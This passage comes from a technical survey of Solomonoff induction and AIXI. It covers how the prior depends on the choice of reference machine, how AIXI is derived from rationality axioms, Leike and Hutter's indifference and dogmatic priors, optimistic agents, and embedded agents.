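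Neth's dilemma is that this approximation reply undermines the convergence reply. Every computable probability measure gives zero probability to some computable sequence, and another measure may give that sequence a positive probability. The convergence theorem requires the measures to give zero probability to the same events. Otherwise, each further observation can push two approximations towards complete disagreement. In Neth's simple example, one predictor treats every bit as a fair coin toss and another is certain that every bit is zero. After a million zeros, the first still gives the next zero a probability of 1/2, while the second gives it 1.

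Allowing only approximations that agree about what is impossible would mean that they all exclude some computable sequence from the start, which Solomonoff induction was supposed to avoid. Neth shows that convergence is not guaranteed, but does not show that two sensible approximations would in fact diverge. Sterkenburg raises the stronger objection that any computable method of prediction counts as an approximation for some universal machine and some limit on computing time. The advice to approximate Solomonoff induction therefore excludes no computable method until someone fixes the machine.

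### Looking for a preferred machine

Müller tried to find a natural weighting of the machines. Let s be a string of a million random bits. One can build a universal machine that prints s on the input 0 and, if the input begins with 1, runs the rest on an ordinary machine. The string s has a weight of about 2^(−1,000,000) on the ordinary machine and at least 1/2 on the altered one. The altered machine needs one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the altered one. Müller reasoned that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. If one machine imitates another at random, which then imitates another, and so on, the share of time this process spends at each machine might measure how natural that machine is.

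Müller proved that no such long-run shares exist for the set of all universal machines. One can construct an endless chain of machines in which each imitates a slightly modified copy of itself, with a probability that rises quickly towards 1. Once the process enters the chain, the probability that it never comes back is at least 0.28. Some smaller sets of machines do have long-run shares, but renaming all the outputs of such a set gives another set that qualifies equally well. The reassignment in the table is one such renaming. Müller thinks this renaming problem will defeat every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine, although the theorems cover only this one construction.

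A different idea is to avoid choosing and average over all the machines. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proved that the resulting priors form exactly the class of Solomonoff priors. Every such average is the prior of some single universal machine. Conversely, every Solomonoff prior, even that of the gruesome machine, is an average over all machines that puts nearly all its weight on a slightly altered version of itself. The choice of a machine thus returns as the choice of weights for the average. (Young's main purpose was to describe learning from a set of separate sequences, where the averaging has uses of its own.)

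*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proposes that people agree on one small machine as a "Schelling point", a choice that people settle on because they expect others to do the same. Each person's background knowledge goes on an extra tape that programs can read. Someone who prefers another programming language puts an interpreter for it on this tape, and programs in that language then need only a short pointer to the interpreter.

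Ebtekar and Hutter's group measure performance by log loss, which is −log₂ q for each bit to which the predictor had given probability q. They prove that on any sequence, the Solomonoff predictor's total loss exceeds a rival's by at most the information about the sequence that is in the rival's code but not on the tape, plus a constant that depends on the agreed machine.

This gives the choice of machine a reasonable interpretation, since building a finite stock of knowledge into the machine has the same effect as putting it on the tape. But it doesn't derive the choice from indifference, because the common machine is chosen by agreement. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that universal priors can distribute their weight arbitrarily over the sequences of any fixed length.

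Their guarantee also fails if the score is the number of wrong guesses. Putnam's construction, applied to the Solomonoff predictor, produces an incomputable sequence on which that predictor gets every bit wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. Sunehag and Hutter use this kind of score in their example of a reward table, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct next bit and −1 for a wrong one. Their agent never faces such a sequence, but only because they assume that a program generates the bits.

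## From prediction to action: how far the principles justify AIXI

Sunehag and Hutter extend their derivation from prediction to action in about a page. Most of the derivation still applies, but AIXI requires several assumptions that prediction did not.

### From guesses to policies

Sunehag and Hutter replace the hidden sequence with a hidden environment and the agent's guess with a policy. A bet is still a row of numbers, one for each program that might be the true one, so the rationality axioms apply as before. They yield AIXI's rule: choose the policy i that maximises Σⱼ pⱼ R(i,j), where pⱼ is the agent's weight on program j and R(i,j) is the reward policy i earns if program j is the true one. Time consistency again requires the agent to update its weights by conditioning.

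The theorem Sunehag and Hutter use requires the rewards in each row to shrink to zero along the list of environments, an assumption they call "somewhat restrictive". AIXI's usual set-up violates it. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and infinitely many programs give a reward of 1 at every step whatever the agent does, so no policy's row tends to zero. The differences between rows don't tend to zero either, because for any two policies that act differently at some point, infinitely many programs give high rewards to one and low rewards to the other. The companion paper's version for bounded rewards fits AIXI, but Sunehag and Hutter then need the repaired monotonicity condition to recover a sum over environments.

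The four principles also take the total reward as given, including how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment that gives a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which the agent first takes a certain action. Without discounting there is no best policy, because waiting one more step always earns a larger reward but waiting forever earns nothing. If each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9, the agent should act at step 4, and if the factor is 0.5, at step 2.

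### Random environments and AIXI's weights

The derivation weights deterministic programs by length. AIXI, as Hutter defines it, also weights random environments. It includes every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below ("lower semicomputable" environments) and gives an environment of Kolmogorov complexity K the weight 2^(−K).

In *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved a theorem for sequences that connects the two. Suppose that on some reference machine the five-bit prefix 01101 means "copy the rest of the program to the output". Any string of n bits can then be printed by a program of n + 5 bits that contains the string itself. Together these programs give every n-bit string the weight 2^(−5) × 2^(−n), the same weight it would get from an agent that gave weight 1/32 to the hypothesis that a fair coin produces the sequence.

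The general proof sorts programs by their interpreters. Each program that prints anything consists of an interpreter for some machine, followed by a program for that machine. Adding up the weights gives

M(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−length(interpreter i)) λᵢ(x),

where λᵢ(x) is the chance that machine i prints something beginning with x when coin tosses supply its input. Every lower semicomputable semimeasure appears among the λᵢ, so the Solomonoff prior is a mixture of random processes. The converse also holds. For any positive weights that a program can approximate from below and that add up to at most 1, some universal machine has exactly that mixture as its prior.

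Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, cite this theorem for environments that respond to actions. Sorting by interpreter still works for these environments, but the proof also needs a machine for every random environment. The construction for sequences appears to work if repeated for each possible series of actions, although Wood and colleagues don't show this.

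Even so, the theorem doesn't give AIXI's particular weights. On the reference machine, the lengths of a random environment's interpreters determine its weight, which need not equal 2^(−K). The weights 2^(−K) meet the conditions of the converse, so even splits on some universal machine give AIXI's mixture exactly, but that machine may not be the one used to measure K. The principles therefore lead to the class of priors that contains AIXI's, but to AIXI's own prior only from a suitable starting machine.

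### Priors that make AIXI fail

A badly chosen universal Turing machine causes a predictor to make only a limited number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter showed with two constructions that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

The "indifference prior" applies to an agent that counts reward only from its first m steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The altered machine reads m extra bits at the start of each program and uses them as a mask. Wherever the mask has a 1, the altered machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the ordinary machine. With m = 1, an environment that gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0 has a reversed version of equal weight, so both actions have an expected reward of 1/2. The same cancellation occurs for every environment and every m, because all masks have equal length. Every policy is therefore optimal, and what AIXI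 does depends only on how it breaks ties. The result fails if the agent's lifetime grows beyond the m for which the machine was built.

The "dogmatic prior" also works for an agent with an unlimited horizon. Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, and any ordinary universal prior. They construct a trap environment that behaves as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward forever once the agent departs from it. They give the trap weight 1/2 and the ordinary prior weight ε/2, for some small ε. The mixture is still universal because every environment keeps a positive weight.

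Let ε be 0.01, and measure value on a scale where 1 is the most the agent could earn. The trap then has 100/101 of the total weight. Departing from the policy is worth at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, because it earns nothing if the trap is real. If following the policy is worth 0.1, the agent follows it, even if some other action would earn the maximum. Experience doesn't change this, because the trap and the ordinary prior make the same predictions as long as the agent follows the policy. The agent departs only if the expected value of continuing to follow the policy falls to about 0.01.

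With such a prior, AIXI can stay forever at a slot machine that pays almost nothing. In a prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit, it can follow a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than random guessing. An agent that looks only one step ahead avoids this, because once it has learned that the policy's next guess is wrong, it loses nothing by guessing differently.

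These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. But requiring that natural machines be able to imitate each other with few extra bits wouldn't exclude the dogmatic one. With ε = 0.01, it needs only seven extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine, and if the policy is simple, the ordinary machine also needs few extra bits to imitate it. For a predictor, seven bits would mean at most seven more mistakes, because it sees the correct bit whatever it guessed. This doesn't carry over to an acting agent, which sees only the consequences of what it did.

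Both constructions are consistent with all four principles. The indifference prior even comes from giving every mask equal weight. An agent can therefore satisfy the principles as well as any other and still do nothing for as long as inaction earns it a small reward.

### What remains of AIXI's optimality

AIXI has the highest expected reward under its own prior by definition, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) treats it that way. Shane Legg and Hutter measure an agent's intelligence by its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents AIXI as the upper bound of this measure, which follows if AIXI and the measure use the same prior. Leike and Hutter proved that if the priors differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Under a suitable prior, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

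A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This criterion doesn't depend on a prior, and Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI meets it. But Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy meets it, so it gives no reason to prefer AIXI. Suppose one policy always plays the worse of two slot machines and another always plays the better one. Some environment gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's first action is the one the first policy would choose, and 0 forever otherwise, so the second policy doesn't do at least as well in every environment. If two policies differ only later, the environment first reproduces the history that leads to their disagreement. Such an environment is always computable, because its program has to contain only that finite history and one action.

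A more useful result is that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. A dogmatic agent will correctly learn that doing nothing earns it 0.1, but not what the alternatives would earn.

The companion paper contains a stronger guarantee, though for a different agent. Sunehag and Hutter consider "relative reward", which is the reward a policy earns from now on, divided by the most that any policy could earn from now on. At the start, maximising expected reward is the same as maximising expected relative reward, provided that one multiplies each environment's weight by the best total achievable in it. As they note, the two criteria can come apart later. Suppose environments A and B have equal weights, and the first step pays 10 in both whatever the agent does:

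| | Total in A | Total in B | Left after step 1 in A | Left after step 1 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 40 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Second policy | 28 | 20 | 18 | 10 |

The first policy has the higher expected reward, 25 against 24. For relative reward the weights become 2/3 and 1/3, and the first policy is again higher, 0.83 against 0.80. The agent learns nothing from the first step. After that step, the first policy still has the higher expected reward, 15 against 14, but the second now has the higher relative reward, 0.73 against 0.67. An agent that maximises relative reward therefore changes its plan, while AIXI doesn't. This means the relative-reward agent, which has the guarantee, violates time consistency in terms of the actual rewards.

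This agent's relative reward is guaranteed to tend to 1, the maximum, only if some series of policies achieves this in every environment that remains possible. The proof compares weighted averages of the shortfall across environments. The successful policies' average tends to zero, and the agent's is no larger. The true environment always keeps at least its original weight, so the agent's shortfall there must also tend to zero.

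For the class of all computable environments, the condition fails. An agent that keeps testing an unpromising option loses reward each time the option proves worthless, but if it stops testing, it does badly if the option later becomes valuable. Leike and Hutter list this kind of optimality as impossible. A weaker kind, which requires the shortfall to vanish only on average over time, is possible, but Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI lacks it. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent achieves it by adding phases of exploration, in some of which it expects to lose a lot of reward. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike proved an asymptotic guarantee for Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly draws an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if it were the true one.

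AIXI's own criterion does better in narrower classes of environments. The policy with the highest expected reward approaches the best possible value if the environment's next response depends only on its present state and the latest action, the agent can always get back to any state (so no mistake is permanent), and the agent looks further and further ahead.

### Looser axioms and optimistic agents

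By 2015 Sunehag and Hutter had narrowed their claim. They wrote that only agents of AIXI's general form satisfy the strict axioms, but this form allows any countable class of environments with any positive weights. Citing Leike and Hutter, they added that the choice of prior "can never be fully objective". They considered the strict axioms appropriate for an agent that can plan its entire life at once. An agent that plans over a shorter period may never explore, because the benefits would come after the period ends.

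For this second kind of agent they proposed looser axioms:

1. The agent either accepts or rejects each bet, and never both.
2. If it rejects a bet, it accepts the reverse of that bet.
3. If it rejects two bets, it rejects any sum of positive multiples of them.
4. It rejects every bet that is certain to lose.

Under the relaxed axioms, the agent may accept both sides of a bet. These axioms yield several sets of probabilities instead of one, and the agent accepts a bet if at least one set gives it a positive expected reward. Suppose an agent uses both (0.3, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.5) as probabilities for two programs. It accepts the bet (2, −1.5), which has an expected reward of 0.25 under the second set, and the bet (−2.1, 1), which has an expected reward of 0.07 under the first. Together these bets lose 0.1 if the first program is true and 0.5 if the second is. Sunehag and Hutter reply that their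 agent doesn't take several bets at once, and that an agent may have to accept a bet to find out how it turns out. This is a reasonable defense of exploration, up to a point, but the agent still loses the protection against combined losses that motivated the strict axioms.

They illustrate the benefit with a line of six places. The agent starts at the first place, where the reward is 0 per step. The reward is −1 per step at the next four places and either 1 or −1 at the last. Suppose the two cases are equally likely and the discount factor is 0.9. Walking to the end is worth about 3.1 if the last place has reward 1, and about −6.1 if it has reward −1 and the agent has to walk back. The expected value is −1.5, so an agent like AIXI stays where it is and never learns which case is true. The optimist walks to the end because it judges each plan by the most favourable environment still possible.

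If the true environment belongs to a known finite class of deterministic environments, this method eventually acts optimally. The agent picks the environment in which it could earn the most reward, follows the best policy for that environment until an observation contradicts it, and then picks again from those that remain. Only finitely many contradictions can occur, and after the last one the agent earns exactly what it would in its chosen environment, which is at least as much as the best policy would earn in the true one. Sunehag and Hutter also bound the number of steps at which the agent does badly. With ten environments, rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's discounted future reward is more than 1 below the best achievable at no more than 207 steps, where the maximum possible is 10.

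The class of all computable environments is infinite, so this bound doesn't apply to it. For this class, the optimistic agent can use several universal priors, each from a different reference machine. It approaches the best achievable value if, at every late enough step, at least one of these priors gives an expected value at least as high as what the best policy would actually earn. AIXI has the same guarantee only if its single prior does so at every such step. Adding priors makes it more likely that one meets this condition, but doesn't ensure it.

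All these guarantees concern how well the agent acts from its current situation, however it got there. Sunehag and Hutter point out that an agent that destroys itself at the first opportunity meets them from then on. They therefore ask for rational choices as well as a guarantee, and they reject BayesExp because it fails even the looser axioms.

### When the environment falls silent

AIXI's prior loses weight as the history grows because some environment programs stop printing. For sequences, Wood and colleagues proved that every Solomonoff prior loses some weight after every string, so choosing another machine can't prevent the loss. AIXI's standard formula adds up the rewards received before the program stops printing and counts nothing afterwards, as though the agent had died.

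Wyeth and Hutter argue that one can equally treat the missing weight as ignorance about what happens next. They examine a cautious version in which the agent assumes the worst continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the two readings give the same values, because the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever.

Otherwise the two interpretations can lead to different actions. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time it has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^(−t). If the ending means death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance about what follows, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 per step, since no lower reward exists in this environment. Always taking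 action 2 is then worth 4/3, and the agent should prefer it.

On the death reading, the zero point of the reward scale also matters. Subtracting 3 from every reward makes action 1 worth −2 and action 2 worth −1/3, so the agent now prefers action 2, which risks ending the interaction. Sunehag and Hutter's principles don't settle any of this, and whoever writes the reward table must choose a number for an environment that stops producing output. Wyeth and Hutter leave open which reading is right and see no inherent reason to assume the worst.

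### Agents inside the world they predict

In the formula Σⱼ pⱼ R(i,j), an environment's weight does not depend on which policy the agent considers. This makes sense if the agent stands outside its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

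In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions as well as their perceptions. In their main example, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. If the probabilities an agent assigns to the copy's actions don't depend on its own choice, defection always has the higher expected reward. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice compares 3 with 1 and cooperates.

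Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational, and the rationality axioms don't settle the disagreement. In the companion paper, Sunehag and Hutter derive a separate set of probabilities for each action and place no condition on why the probabilities differ. The derivation of AIXI has a single list of weights because its set-up treats the environment as a program fixed independently of the policy.

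Other agents also create a problem for the computability principle. AIXI's policy is incomputable, so AIXI gives no weight to a world that contains a second AIXI. The results about learning require the true environment to have some weight. Expanding the class to include the missing policies changes which policies are best, and the new best policies may be missing from the expanded class. Meulemans and colleagues solve this for their own agents with a predictor that makes consistent predictions about worlds containing agents that use the same predictor.
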